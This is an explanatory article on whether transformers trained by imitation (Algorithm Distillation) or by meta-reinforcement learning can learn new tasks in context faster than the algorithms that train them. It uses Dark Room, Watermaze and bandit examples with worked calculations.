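# Can transformers improve on the reinforcement-learning algorithms that train them?

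## Where an agent can learn: in its context or in its weights

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent gets better at a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for the results. The agent is usually a neural network, and a training algorithm improves it by repeatedly adjusting its weights, the many numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Learning this way takes a great deal of practice. According to *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), the best results of that time on Atari video games required tens of thousands of episodes per game, or nearly 40 days of nonstop play, compared with two hours for a human player.

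One response to this problem is to build networks that keep improving at a new task after their weights have stopped changing. Such a network receives a running record of its actions and the rewards that followed, and it acts better as the record grows. Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, define it by where the adaptation happens: the agent uses its interaction history to infer the task and choose better actions, while its weights stay fixed. The network is now usually a transformer, the design behind large language models. It must first be trained, often with the help of an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, so the question is whether it can end up with a better way of learning than the algorithm it came from. The answer depends on what "learning", "better" and "came from" mean,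 and the literature is not consistent about any of them.

### Dark Room and the vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Dark Room, a small simulated world, illustrates nearly all the concepts. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) at the AI company DeepMind used it as one of their tests in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*. The room is a grid of 9 by 9 squares, one of which is the goal. The agent starts in the centre and at each step moves left, right, up or down, or stays put. It cannot see the goal and receives only its own coordinates and a reward, which is 1 when it reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. After 20 steps the episode ends and the agent returns to the centre, while the goal stays where it was. Each goal position counts as a separate task, which makes 81 tasks. Marks (2022), in *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, gives that count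 and adds that this is an unusually narrow idea of what makes two tasks different.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The return is the sum of the rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Laskin and colleagues set γ to 0.99 for the algorithm they ran in Dark Room, so a reward 20 steps ahead counted for about 82% of its full value. If the goal is three squares to the right of the centre, the best policy is to walk there and stay. The return is then 18, counting each step on the goal as a reward of 1 and ignoring the discount.

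An agent that does not know where the goal is has to explore, which means giving up reward it might get now for information it can use later. It also faces the problem of credit assignment. If the agent reaches the goal on its twelfth step, only that step earns a reward, but some of the earlier steps brought it closer and others did not. The learning algorithm has to find out which steps helped.

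Someone who knew the rules of a Dark Room task could always locate the goal within four episodes, or 80 steps. They could plan four routes of 20 squares, each starting from the centre, that together cover the other 80 squares. If none of the 80 gives a reward, the goal is the centre. A general-purpose algorithm starts without this knowledge. It acts at random until it happens on a reward, adjusts the weights a little to make the actions before the reward more probable, and repeats this many times. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) say that a standard algorithm may need hundreds of thousands of interactions for a single goal in a very similar toy problem, where the goal is somewhere on a circle around the starting point. Most of the gap between 80 and hundreds of thousands comes from not knowing what all the tasks have in common, which a network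 could learn in advance.

### How a transformer acts on a record

A transformer takes in a sequence, its context, and predicts what comes next. For a language model, the sequence is text. In Dark Room, it is a log of coordinates, actions and rewards, and the transformer predicts the next action. It outputs a probability for each of the five actions, and the program samples one. The simulation then supplies the new coordinates and the reward, which go at the end of the log. Once the context is full, the oldest entries drop out.

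Attention lets an early entry in the log affect a later decision. The network multiplies each entry, encoded as numbers, by three matrices of weights to get three lists of numbers called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current entry's query with the keys of the earlier entries, converts the match scores into shares that add up to one, and averages the values in those proportions. In symbols this is softmax(QKᵀ/√D)V, where D is the length of the lists and softmax turns scores into shares. If the log contains a reward at column 8, row 2, a network with suitable weights can give that entry a large share at the start of the next episode and make "right" or "up" the most probable move. With no reward in the log, the same weights would produce an exploratory move.

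Run and Ding write such a policy as π_θ(a_t | o_t, C_t), the probability of action a at time t given the current observation o and the context C. The weights θ are constant, so the probabilities change only when the observation or context does. In *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Moeini, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why this is useful in practice. Agents ordinarily improve through backward passes, which use a lot of computation to work out how each weight should change. An agent that learns in context doesn't need them on a new task.

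### Three timescales

Within a single episode, an agent can change its actions without learning anything. Suppose a network's weights already encode a goal at column 8, row 2. The agent goes right from the centre, at column 5, row 5, and up from column 8, row 5. Its actions change only because its position changes.

A trial is a series of episodes with the same goal, during which the agent keeps its record of earlier attempts. Suppose that in episode 1 the agent searches one part of the room and gets a return of 0. In episode 2 it searches another part, reaches the goal on step 14 and stays there, for a return of 7. In episode 3 it walks straight to the goal in six steps and gets a return of 15. The return has risen with no change in the weights. If the experimenter now moves the goal and empties the context, the agent has to search again, and is no better or worse at it than in episode 1.

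Training changes a network's weights, and those changes persist from one context to the next. A network trained on one goal will, after enough episodes, walk to that goal without a log, and will keep walking there even when the goal is elsewhere. When training covers many different goals, storing any single position in the weights is not useful, so training favors weights that use the log well.

Reacting and improving can be hard to tell apart within an episode. An agent that reaches the goal on step 14 and stays there is using a fact it did not have on step 13. The reset gives a clearer test, because an agent that then heads straight for the goal from the centre must be using what it learned in an earlier episode. Experimenters therefore plot the return against the number of episodes played.

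Much of the literature describes improvement over a whole trial as learning "within an episode", which confuses readers who take an episode to be one attempt. This is partly because papers define the words differently. Duan and colleagues define a trial as a series of episodes on one fixed task, and their network keeps its memory between episodes but not between trials. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues use the words nearly the other way round in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn* (2016). Their "episode" is the entire stay on one task, after which they reset the network's memory, and in their slot-machine experiments a "trial" is a single lever pull, with 100 pulls to an episode in the simplest case. *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* (2023) calls the whole stay a "meta-episode". In *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026), which deals with language models, an episode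 is again one attempt, and the context for each new episode consists of the earlier attempts with their rewards.

| Work | One attempt at the task | The whole stay on one task |
|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | episode | trial |
| Wang and colleagues | trial | episode |
| Beck and colleagues | episode | trial or lifetime |
| *Recurrent Hypernetworks are Surprisingly Strong in Meta-RL* | episode | meta-episode |

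Beck and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. We can treat the goal's position as a part of the world's state that the agent cannot observe. A trial of ten attempts then becomes one long episode of a larger problem, and the returns to the centre are events within it. The best policy for the larger problem depends on the history, or on a sufficient summary of it, such as the probability of each task given what has happened so far. That summary is easy to keep in Dark Room. All 81 squares start out equally probable, and every unrewarded visit rules one out, so after 20 steps over new squares without a reward, each of the remaining 61 has a probability of 1/61. "Learning the task" and "acting well while a fact is hidden" are therefore two descriptions of the same behaviour. Some of the later disagreement about whether these networks learn at all goes back to this equivalence.

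### Two algorithms behind one network

The phrase "the algorithm used to train it" can mean the algorithm whose behaviour supplied the training data or the algorithm that set the network's weights. These are different algorithms in Algorithm Distillation, the method of Laskin and colleagues. The researchers first ran a source algorithm, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm A3C (Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic), separately on many Dark Room tasks. They saved 2,000 learning histories, each recording a run from its clumsy first episodes to its competent last ones. They then trained a transformer to predict A3C's next action at each point in a history, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability that the transformer gave to that action. This second procedure, the outer algorithm, is imitation. The transformer's input includes the rewards, but the training objective does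 not favour getting more of them.

Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues had no recorded histories for a network to imitate. They let a network act on one task after another and used a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adjust its weights to increase the total reward over its time on each task. This approach is called meta-reinforcement learning. Here the outer algorithm is a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and there is no source algorithm. The same algorithm can serve in either role. Laskin and colleagues used A3C as the source algorithm for their transformer in the Dark Room experiments, and as the outer algorithm for the RL² network they compared it with.

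However its weights were produced, the trained network carries out some procedure of its own when it is given a new task, and this procedure is the inner algorithm. Beck and colleagues define a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function from data to a policy, and Laskin and colleagues use the word "algorithm" for any policy that depends on a history long enough to span learning updates. Both definitions are broad enough to include a transformer that responds only crudely to a long history, so saying that such a network implements a learning algorithm claims little. The interesting claims are about how good that algorithm is compared with particular alternatives.

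Algorithm Distillation has to be compared with its source algorithm because its outer algorithm, imitation, cannot be run in a new Dark Room without actions to copy. In meta-reinforcement learning, one can run the outer algorithm from scratch on the new task and compare it directly with the trained transformer.

### Four yardsticks

Sample efficiency is how little interaction a learner needs to reach a given score on a new task, and final performance is the score at which it levels off. A learner can do better than another on one measure and worse on the other, as Laskin and colleagues found. Their transformer needed less data than its source algorithm but levelled off at a slightly lower score, though it used one set of weights for all tasks while the source algorithm used a separate set for each.

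The range of tasks is how far a new task can depart from the training tasks before the procedure fails. A3C can start on almost any task that offers a reward. An inner algorithm fitted to Dark Room may rely on regularities that held throughout its training, for instance that the goal stays put during a trial. Run and Ding's survey is about this kind of failure. If the goal moves halfway through a trial, the old rewards in the log become misleading, and more context can make the agent worse.

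Total cost adds in everything spent before the new task arrives. Beck and colleagues describe the bargain as better sample efficiency on new tasks, paid for with more data in training and less generality afterwards. How bad the bargain can be is easiest to see with numbers, and the ones that follow are invented. Suppose A3C needs 2,000 episodes to reach a set score on a new Dark Room task and the transformer needs 50, which makes the transformer 40 times as sample-efficient. Its pre-training used A3C's histories from 60 tasks, or 120,000 episodes, and the computation on them cost as much as a further 75,000. That is 195,000 episodes before the first new task. Each new task saves 1,950, so the number of new tasks needed to repay the pre-training is

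195,000 ÷ (2,000 − 50) = 100.

Counting pre-training, the transformer would use as many episodes as A3C after 100 new tasks, 200,000 each. But Dark Room has only 81 tasks, and 60 of them were used for training. On the remaining 21, A3C would need 42,000 episodes. The transformer is much more sample-efficient on new tasks, but its total including pre-training would be 196,050 episodes, more than four times as many.

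A3C's training on the 60 training tasks also produced 60 usable policies, so its 120,000 episodes could reasonably be left out of the count. The break-even point would then be 39 new tasks, which is still more than 21. If the student needed only one episode per task instead of 50, the break-even point would fall only from 100 to 98. Nearly all of the episodes go to pre-training, so the result depends on how many new tasks the student can handle, and that range is also a question of resources.

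The calculation counts every episode equally, wherever it takes place. Beck and colleagues give the example of a robot cook that must adapt to each new kitchen. Random behaviour in somebody's home is slow and possibly dangerous, so avoiding it may justify a large amount of practice in simulation. People who accept that trade-off can agree with every figure above and still prefer the student.

Laskin and colleagues argue that a transformer can imitate the recorded learning of another algorithm and become more data-efficient than that algorithm. Wang and colleagues hold that training a network for reward over many related tasks can give it a learning procedure that is very different from the algorithm that trains it, and more sample-efficient. Sceptics argue that such networks mostly recognise which task from a familiar family they face and apply a known solution. Marks takes this view of Dark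 Room, where he suspects that the transformer simply returns to the place where an earlier episode ended in a reward. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues more broadly that a network with fixed weights cannot reproduce what a learning algorithm achieves by changing its weights over millions of steps.

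## The case that a transformer can learn faster than the algorithm it imitates

By 2022, transformers trained on recorded behaviour could play many video games, but they did not get better with practice. The Multi-Game Decision Transformer needed further training to play a new Atari game. DeepMind's Gato, which carries out many kinds of task with one set of weights, needed an expert's demonstration for a new task. Laskin and colleagues attributed this to the training data. Records of experts that have finished learning contain no examples of improvement. Some networks had trained on records of agents that were still learning, but they processed too few steps at a time. The original Decision Transformer took in 10 to 17 steps of Atari games that could last thousands, too few to show whether an agent was learning.

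Algorithm Distillation keeps the records in order and gives the transformer a context that covers several episodes. Laskin and colleagues argue that the transformer can then accurately predict the agent's next action only if it represents how the policy improves.

### How Algorithm Distillation works

The researchers first collect N learning histories, each from a run of the source algorithm on a task drawn at random. In principle any reinforcement-learning algorithm can be the source. Laskin and colleagues used A3C, DQN (Deep Q-Network, which learns to estimate the return from each action) and UCB, a simple rule for choosing between slot machines without a neural network.

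They then train the transformer. At each training step they pick stretches of c consecutive steps from the histories, starting at random points, with c large enough to cover several episodes. Whole histories would be too expensive, because the cost of attention grows with the square of the length. Written out, the loss that the outer algorithm minimises is:

L(θ) = −Σₙ Σₜ log P_θ(aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ | hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾, oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾)

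Here θ stands for the transformer's weights, n indexes the N histories, and t indexes the steps in each. At step t of history n, the source algorithm saw observation oₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ and took action aₜ⁽ⁿ⁾. All earlier observations, actions and rewards, or in practice as many as fit in the context, make up hₜ₋₁⁽ⁿ⁾. P_θ is the probability the transformer gave to the source algorithm's action. With five possible actions, a uniform guess gives that action a probability of 0.2 and adds −log 0.2, or about 1.61, to the loss. A probability of 0.9 adds only about 0.11.

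In the test, the transformer starts a task with an empty context and no demonstration, so it can learn only from its own attempts.

A network trained to predict a learning agent's actions can get better at the task because accurate prediction requires anticipating the agent's improvement. Suppose the context holds four episodes in which an A3C agent in Dark Room goes right from the centre 50% of the time, and A3C's next update is about to raise that figure. A transformer that continues the policy in its context will predict 50% again and be slightly wrong. It can predict more accurately by inferring from the rewards which actions A3C is about to favour. Laskin and colleagues call this a policy improvement operator, meaning a procedure that turns the behaviour in the context into somewhat better behaviour. When the transformer's own episodes fill the context, each improvement becomes the starting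 point for the next.

The loss favours this more strongly the faster the source algorithm improves. If A3C's probability of going right rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a transformer that still predicts 0.50 has an average loss only 0.0002 above the minimum. If the probability rises to 0.60, the difference is 0.02, a hundred times as much, because it grows roughly with the square of the change. The argument is therefore weak for neighbouring episodes of a slow learner, but much stronger when the context spans visible progress.

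### What the experiments found

For the grid tasks, the researchers collected 2,000 learning histories from A3C with 100 actors, copies of the agent that play at the same time and share one set of weights. The tasks included Dark Room and a harder 17-by-17 version in which the goal gives a reward only once per episode.

The largest family of grid tasks was Dark Key-to-Door. The agent earns a reward of 1 for finding an invisible key in a 9 by 9 room and another for then reaching an invisible door. Episodes last 50 steps and begin on a random square. The key and the door can each be on any of the 81 squares, so there are 81² = 6,561 tasks. The histories covered fewer than 2,000 of them, but the transformer still came close to the best possible return on test tasks, most of which were not in the histories.

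Watermaze is a three-dimensional simulation based on a classic test of spatial memory in rats. The agent has to find a hidden platform and receives only 72-by-96-pixel images, in which patterns on the walls can serve as landmarks. The platform can be anywhere, so the number of tasks is unlimited. DQN with 16 actors generated the 4,000 histories for Watermaze.

The researchers trained five transformers for each environment and tested each one 20 times, for 1,000 episodes in the grid rooms and 160 in Watermaze. In every environment, the return rose with practice, and the transformers needed much less interaction than the source algorithm. As an approximate upper limit, Laskin and colleagues used RL², which trains a network directly for reward, and ran it for a billion steps. Algorithm Distillation matched RL² in the grid rooms and came within 13% of it on Watermaze, although the transformer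 learned only from recordings. The method does not depend on the transformer design, since an older type of recurrent network also learned in context on Dark Key-to-Door, though less well.

The most informative comparison is with a transformer of the same design and context length, trained only on data from agents that had finished learning. Its return stayed flat or fell in Dark Room, the harder version of Dark Room, and Watermaze. These agents headed straight for the goal, so the transformer had no examples of searching to imitate. It improved slightly in Dark Key-to-Door because the random starting square sometimes put it next to the key.

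Both transformers had a long context, so that alone cannot explain the difference. But learning histories contain searching and failure as well as improvement, and none of these has to come from a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Zisman, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning from Noise Distillation*, produced artificial histories by adding random actions to an existing policy's behaviour and gradually reducing their number. Transformers trained on these histories also learned in context. What the transformer acquires may therefore have little to do with how A3C updates its weights, since a record of behaviour going from clumsy to competent can be enough to produce in-context learning.

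Laskin and colleagues also tested whether the transformer improves on the behaviour in its context or only repeats it. They filled the context in Dark Room with episodes from different points in A3C's learning on held-out tasks, from almost random play to almost expert play. The expert-only network improved slightly, then stayed near the level of the episodes it was given. The Algorithm Distillation transformer kept improving from every starting level until it was close to the best return, and it got there sooner from a better start. This is good evidence of improvement within the context, though Marks's suspicion that the transformer just returns to a rewarded place applies to this test too.

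### How much context the transformer needs

If the transformer learns from earlier episodes, it should fail to learn when they do not fit in its context. Laskin and colleagues trained versions with different context lengths and found the first signs of improvement when the context held about one episode. Near-optimal learning required a context of two to four episodes. A one-episode context can help because, at the start of a new episode, it still contains most of the previous one.

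In a later experiment from *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026) recorded UCB playing slot machines and inserted 50 random actions without reward between the first 50 pulls and the last 50. A transformer with a short context lost the results of the early pulls during the interruption and had to explore again. A transformer whose context covered the whole record kept those results, but it did much worse when the interruption lasted 100 or 200 steps, longer than any in its training data.

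The necessary context length also varies with the task. *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba* (Beaussant and Mounsif, 2025) applied the method to four simulated robot tasks, using Mamba, a type of network whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of its input. One task was to make a cheetah-like robot run at a speed that the agent had to discover from its rewards. Only the version with an entire learning history in its context, thinned out to shorten it, learned this effectively. In the simplest task, where a two-jointed arm had to reach a hidden target, a shorter context made learning more efficient. The finding of two to four episodes is therefore specific to small grid rooms.

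### Where the extra speed comes from

A faithful copy of a slow learner should be slow, so the gain in sample efficiency needs an explanation. A formula derived by Ma and colleagues is helpful here. They show that the transformer with the lowest possible loss would choose its actions like this:

π*(a | x) = Σ_M P(M | x) · P_φ(a | x, M)

In this formula, x is the record so far, M is a possible task and φ is the source algorithm. The transformer estimates how probable each task is, given the record. It then averages the actions the source algorithm would take on those tasks after that record, giving more weight to the more probable tasks.

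The transformer's estimate of the task makes no difference if its context contains the complete record of A3C's experience. A3C with one actor chooses actions according to its weights, which depend only on their initial values and its experience since. A perfect imitator with all of that experience in its context would choose as A3C does and learn just as slowly. To learn faster, the transformer must either imitate A3C imperfectly or have only part of that experience in its context. In both settings where Laskin and colleagues found faster learning, the record leaves out much of the original algorithm's experience.

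**Many actors.** In the main experiments, A3C's 100 actors play separate copies of the same task and update their shared weights with experience from all of them, but each saved history covers only one actor. Suppose A3C needs 20,000 episodes to master a task (an invented figure). Each actor plays only 200 of them, so its history shows an agent going from random play to mastery in 200 episodes. A transformer that imitates this history well will also need about 200 episodes on a new task, a hundredth of what A3C needs, with no other actors to help it.

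Laskin and colleagues describe the gain as a by-product of turning a many-stream algorithm into a single-stream one. The gain does not save elapsed time, because 100 actors can play 20,000 episodes in the time one agent takes to play 200.

The transformer still cannot see what the other 99 actors discover. One actor in Dark Room may start drifting towards column 8, row 2 before it has ever been there, because other actors have found the goal. The transformer cannot predict this, since other histories that begin the same way drift elsewhere, so its best prediction is a mixture of directions. Once the actor has received a reward on that square, its history identifies the task. The formula then gives all the weight to what A3C does on that task, so the transformer can respond to a single reward as strongly as A3C does after many. It can do this because its parameters store what it learned in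 training about what the tasks have in common, which makes up for the missing experience.

Laskin and colleagues ran A3C with a single actor, because comparing the episode count of 100 actors with that of one transformer might seem unfair. They ran it on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks for 2,000 episodes each, then trained a transformer on every tenth episode, which reduced each history to 200 episodes. On test tasks, the transformer learned much faster than A3C.

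Suppose that over a history of 1,000 episodes the return rises in a straight line from 0 to the maximum of 2, or by 0.002 per episode. Keeping only every tenth episode leaves 100, and the return now rises by 0.02 from each one to the next. In the full history, a context of four episodes might contain episodes 497 to 500, and the transformer would learn to produce something like episode 501. In the thinned history, the context contains episodes 470, 480, 490 and 500, and the next episode is 510. The transformer has no information about the gaps, so it learns that the next episode's return should be 0.02 higher.

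| Transformer's episode on a new task | Episode of the original history that it resembles | Return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 500 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.00 |

With perfect imitation, the transformer would reach the maximum in 100 episodes instead of 1,000. It would also have to make each improvement with a tenth of the evidence, since A3C also learned from the nine skipped episodes. This is possible because A3C makes poor use of its evidence. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (Son, Lee and Kim, 2025) points out that such algorithms change their policies gradually, and sometimes deliberately prevent abrupt changes. After they find something useful, they may need several updates before their policies fully reflect it, and they repeat poor actions in the meantime. Skipping episodes removes many of these repetitions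 from the training data.

The same reasoning shows why skipping ever more episodes would not help. Keeping one in 500 would leave two episodes out of 1,000, and no agent can be sure of mastering Dark Key-to-Door that quickly. An episode's 50 steps are too few to visit all 81 squares, so an agent may need two episodes just to find the key. Beaussant and Mounsif kept between one in four and one in ten episodes, depending on the task. They report that learning becomes unstable when the gaps are too large, while gaps that are too small require more computation and may make the transformer learn less efficiently. Moeini and colleagues cite a related finding by Kirsch and colleagues (2023) that the rate of improvement in the training histories directly affects how fast the trained agent improves.

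The researchers therefore largely choose the transformer's speed when they prepare the data. But the transformer still has to produce the larger improvements on a new task, from its own experience, and A3C could not safely do the same just by making its updates ten times as large. The result supports the claim that a network can learn a more sample-efficient procedure than its source for a particular family of tasks, but it gives less support to the idea that imitation alone discovers such a procedure. Training a transformer on the full 2,000-episode histories would show how much of the gain depends on skipping.

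### The four yardsticks applied

The transformer was clearly more sample-efficient than its source in both settings, though the source still had slightly better final performance. Later work suggests that this gap can be larger outside grid rooms. Beaussant and Mounsif treated the source algorithm's final score as the ideal result. Their version of Algorithm Distillation came close to that score in the simple reaching task but fell further short in the other three. A weak source also limits the transformer. When Ma and colleagues repeated the Dark Key-to-Door experiment, their source algorithm performed poorly, and methods given extra information, such as the best action in each situation, scored higher than Algorithm Distillation.

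The range of tasks a transformer can learn depends on how many tasks its training covers. Laskin and colleagues varied this number in Dark Key-to-Door and tested every transformer on the same new tasks for 300 episodes. With 1, 9 or 18 training tasks, the transformers did not improve. With 37, 75 or 151, they improved somewhat but did not reach a good return. The best results came from 1,212 and 2,424 training tasks, about 18% and 37% of all possible tasks. The new tasks had the same room, rules and rewards as the training tasks. Laskin and colleagues also tested a transformer under less familiar conditions, on slot machines with reversed rewards, and it did nearly as well as UCB.

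The single-actor experiment also allows a rough estimate of total cost. A3C played 2,048 × 2,000 = 4,096,000 episodes to produce the histories. Suppose that A3C needs all 2,000 episodes to learn a new task and that the transformer needs 200, the length of the thinned histories. Each new task then saves 1,800 episodes, and the number needed to repay the collection of the data is

4,096,000 ÷ 1,800 ≈ 2,276.

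If the 2,048 training tasks were all different, 4,513 remain. A3C would need about 9.0 million episodes to learn all of these, and the transformer about 5.0 million, including the episodes in its training histories. Dark Room has too few tasks for the transformer to save more episodes than its training histories use, but Dark Key-to-Door has enough. The estimate leaves out the computation for training the transformer and the source algorithm's slightly higher final score.

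Much of the work since 2022 has tried to reduce these drawbacks. Learning histories are hard to collect, so *Vintix* (2025) extends the artificial histories of Zisman and colleagues to robots and other systems with continuous actions. Ma and colleagues have the transformer compress older episodes into a memory of fixed size. This cut the computation per action to 19% of the original method's in Dark Room and 42% in Dark Key-to-Door, with returns at least as high. Son and colleagues train the transformer to predict the consequences of actions as well as the actions themselves, so that it can compare several options before acting and doesn't have to repeat its source's slow progress. Adding this to Algorithm Distillation raised a simulated robot arm's success rate at inserting a peg from 73% to 83%, but lowered its success rate at reaching for a target from 86% to 84%. *VLRLA* (2026) applies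 in-context reinforcement learning to physical robots controlled by models that process images and language.

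## The case that training for reward can produce a better learning procedure

A transformer that imitates learning histories can only draw on the kinds of behaviour they contain. Algorithm Distillation sped up A3C's progress but kept A3C's way of exploring. If the source algorithm never gives up reward in one episode to get more in later ones, the transformer has no example of that behaviour to imitate. Supporters of meta-reinforcement learning therefore train the network directly for reward over whole trials, without a source algorithm. Wang and colleagues argue that the resulting procedure can have its own way of exploring and its own rate of learning.

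### What the outer algorithm maximises

For a trial of n episodes with T steps each, Duan and colleagues maximise this objective:

J(θ) = E_{M∼p} [ Σₖ Σₜ γ^{(k−1)T + t − 1} · r_{k,t} ]

Here M is a task drawn from the task distribution p, and r_{k,t} is the reward at step t of episode k. The expectation E averages over tasks and over the actions that the network with weights θ samples. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the same kind of sum for a single episode of a single task. Summing over episodes gives exploration a value, because information from the first episode can raise the reward in all later ones.

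Wang and colleagues built a slot machine that shows the effect of summing reward over a longer period. It has eleven arms, and a trial lasts five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1, and the position of the good arm changes from trial to trial. The eleventh arm never pays more than 1, but its payout identifies the good arm. A payout of 0.2, for example, means arm 2. An agent that maximized only its next reward would avoid the eleventh arm, which pays 0.55 on average, while the others average 1.4. But over five pulls, using the eleventh arm once and the good arm four times earns 20.55 on average, while searching the ten arms one by one earns 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm first and the good arm from then on. Two standard methods, UCB and Thompson sampling, could not use the information from the eleventh arm.

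A slow outer algorithm can produce this fast behaviour because it strengthens responses to the log. Early in training the network pulls arms at random. Occasionally it pulls the eleventh arm, receives 0.2, and pulls arm 2 next, and the outer algorithm makes that response to that log slightly more probable. In another trial the same thing happens with 0.7 and arm 7. A general preference for arm 2 helps in the first trial but hurts in the second, so it does not build up, while the link between the payout and the right arm helps in every trial. Strengthening that link takes many trials because each update is small, but once it is strong, a single payout determines the next pull. The size of the outer algorithm's updates limits how fast the weights change in training, but not how sharply the finished network reacts to a reward.

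### A two-armed bandit in numbers

Researchers call slot-machine problems like this one bandits, and a bandit with two arms is simple enough to work out in full. Suppose one arm pays 1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%. The agent knows these odds but not which arm is which. Its first pull is a guess, worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50 on average.

If the arm pays, the probability that it is the good one rises to

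(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

If the first pull gives no reward, the other arm is the good one with the same probability, 0.9. Either way, the agent knows which arm is more likely to be good, and pulling that arm second has an expected reward of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The best rule for the remaining pulls is to keep a tally. A win on the left arm or a loss on the right arm counts as a point for the left, and the opposite results count as points for the right. The agent pulls whichever arm is ahead and chooses at random when they are tied. Both arms are equally informative here, so the agent gives up no information by always pulling the one that looks better. Over ten pulls it can expect 8.38 wins, compared with 9 for an agent that knew the better arm from the start.

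A general-purpose rule cannot treat a loss on one arm as evidence about the other, so it has to try both. UCB starts by pulling each arm once. Those two pulls bring 1.0 on average, and even if the rule then picked the better arm every time, the other eight would bring at most 7.2 on average, for a total of 8.2. A rule that pulls each arm twice before choosing averages at most 7.4.

Now suppose the arms pay 50% and 40% of the time and the agent goes on using the tally.

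| Pull | Chance of choosing the better arm (90% and 10%) | Expected payout | Chance of choosing the better arm (50% and 40%) | Expected payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50% | 0.450 |
| 2 | 90% | 0.82 | 55% | 0.455 |
| 4 | 97% | 0.88 | 57% | 0.457 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.90 | 62% | 0.462 |

No rule could do much better over ten pulls, because the arms are so alike. The larger problem is that the agent would commit to an arm on too little evidence. In the original problem, an arm with a two-point lead has a 98.8% probability of being the better one, so an agent could reasonably stop experimenting and keep to it. With payouts of 50% and 40%, two wins in a row on one arm justify a probability of only 61%. Starting from a level score, the better arm has a 27.5% chance of going two points ahead before the score is level again, and the worse arm has an 18% chance. The agent would therefore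 settle on the worse arm in about 40% of trials (18 ÷ 45.5). A slower rule that kept comparing the arms' average payouts would eventually find the better one.

An agent that never stops experimenting can also get stuck. If the arms win 80% and 60% of the time, even the worse arm wins more often than it loses, so its lead tends to grow. The tally rule then stays on the worse arm forever in about 23% of trials.

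Wang and colleagues trained networks on the first of these problems, among others, and found the same pattern. Networks trained on two arms whose payout rates add up to 100% did about as well on such arms as the best method designed for bandits. When the two rates were independent, they did worse than a network without this specialised training. Training on rates of 75% and 25% did carry over to the harder case of 60% and 40%, because the same tally is the best rule whenever the two rates add up to 100%.

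### The best possible inner algorithm

The tally rule is a Bayes-optimal procedure. Such a procedure tracks how probable each task is, as in the Dark Room calculation, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the trial, taking into account what the action would reveal. No other way of turning a log into actions achieves a higher average J on that distribution of tasks.

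This ceiling also applies to the outer algorithm. A3C run from scratch on a new task also turns a record of experience into actions, so its average reward over the task distribution cannot exceed the Bayes-optimal average for trials of the same length. A perfectly trained inner algorithm would therefore do at least as well as its outer algorithm on average across the range of tasks used in training. It may still do worse on a single task. For example, always pulling the left arm beats using the tally whenever the left arm is the good one. Whether one learning procedure is better than another therefore depends on the range of tasks and the weight given to each.

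*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training can approach this ceiling without anyone programming in Bayes' rule. The network can remember a summary instead of the whole log. In the two-armed bandit, the difference between the scores is enough. Training also replaces the hard problem of calculating probabilities with the easier one of fitting a function to examples. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the theory on bandits and prediction tasks. The trained networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents, and the internal states of the two kinds of agent were similar enough that each could approximately simulate the other.

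The same theory explains the false confidence in the example with 50% and 40%. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a Bayes-optimal agent acts in a new situation as if it knew exactly how uncertain it was. It has no separate response for when it discovers that its assumptions about the range of tasks are wrong. The paper proposes changes to training that make agents more sensitive to this kind of ignorance.

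### How close the early networks came

Duan et al. and Wang et al. used recurrent networks, which carry a fixed-size memory from step to step. Duan et al. trained theirs with TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. They tested the network on bandits with randomly chosen payout rates and on randomly generated tasks with ten situations and five actions.

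| Task | Length of trial | Random play | RL² | Best established method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, 5 arms | 10 pulls | 5.0 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Bandit, 10 arms | 100 pulls | 49.9 | 83.5 | 82.8 |
| Bandit, 50 arms | 500 pulls | 249.6 | 438.9 | 463.7 |
| Random tasks | 10 episodes | 100.1 | 156.2 | 150.2 |
| Random tasks | 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1,913.7 | 1,973.9 |

RL² did best when trials were short. Most established methods are designed to do well in the long run, so they explore too much when there are only ten episodes. Duan and colleagues think their network learned to settle sooner on what already seemed to work. In long trials the advantage disappeared. On the bandit with 50 arms, RL²'s improvement over random play was only 88% of that achieved by the Gittins index. This method from 1979 scores each arm and is Bayes-optimal for independent arms when the trial has no end and later rewards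 count for less.

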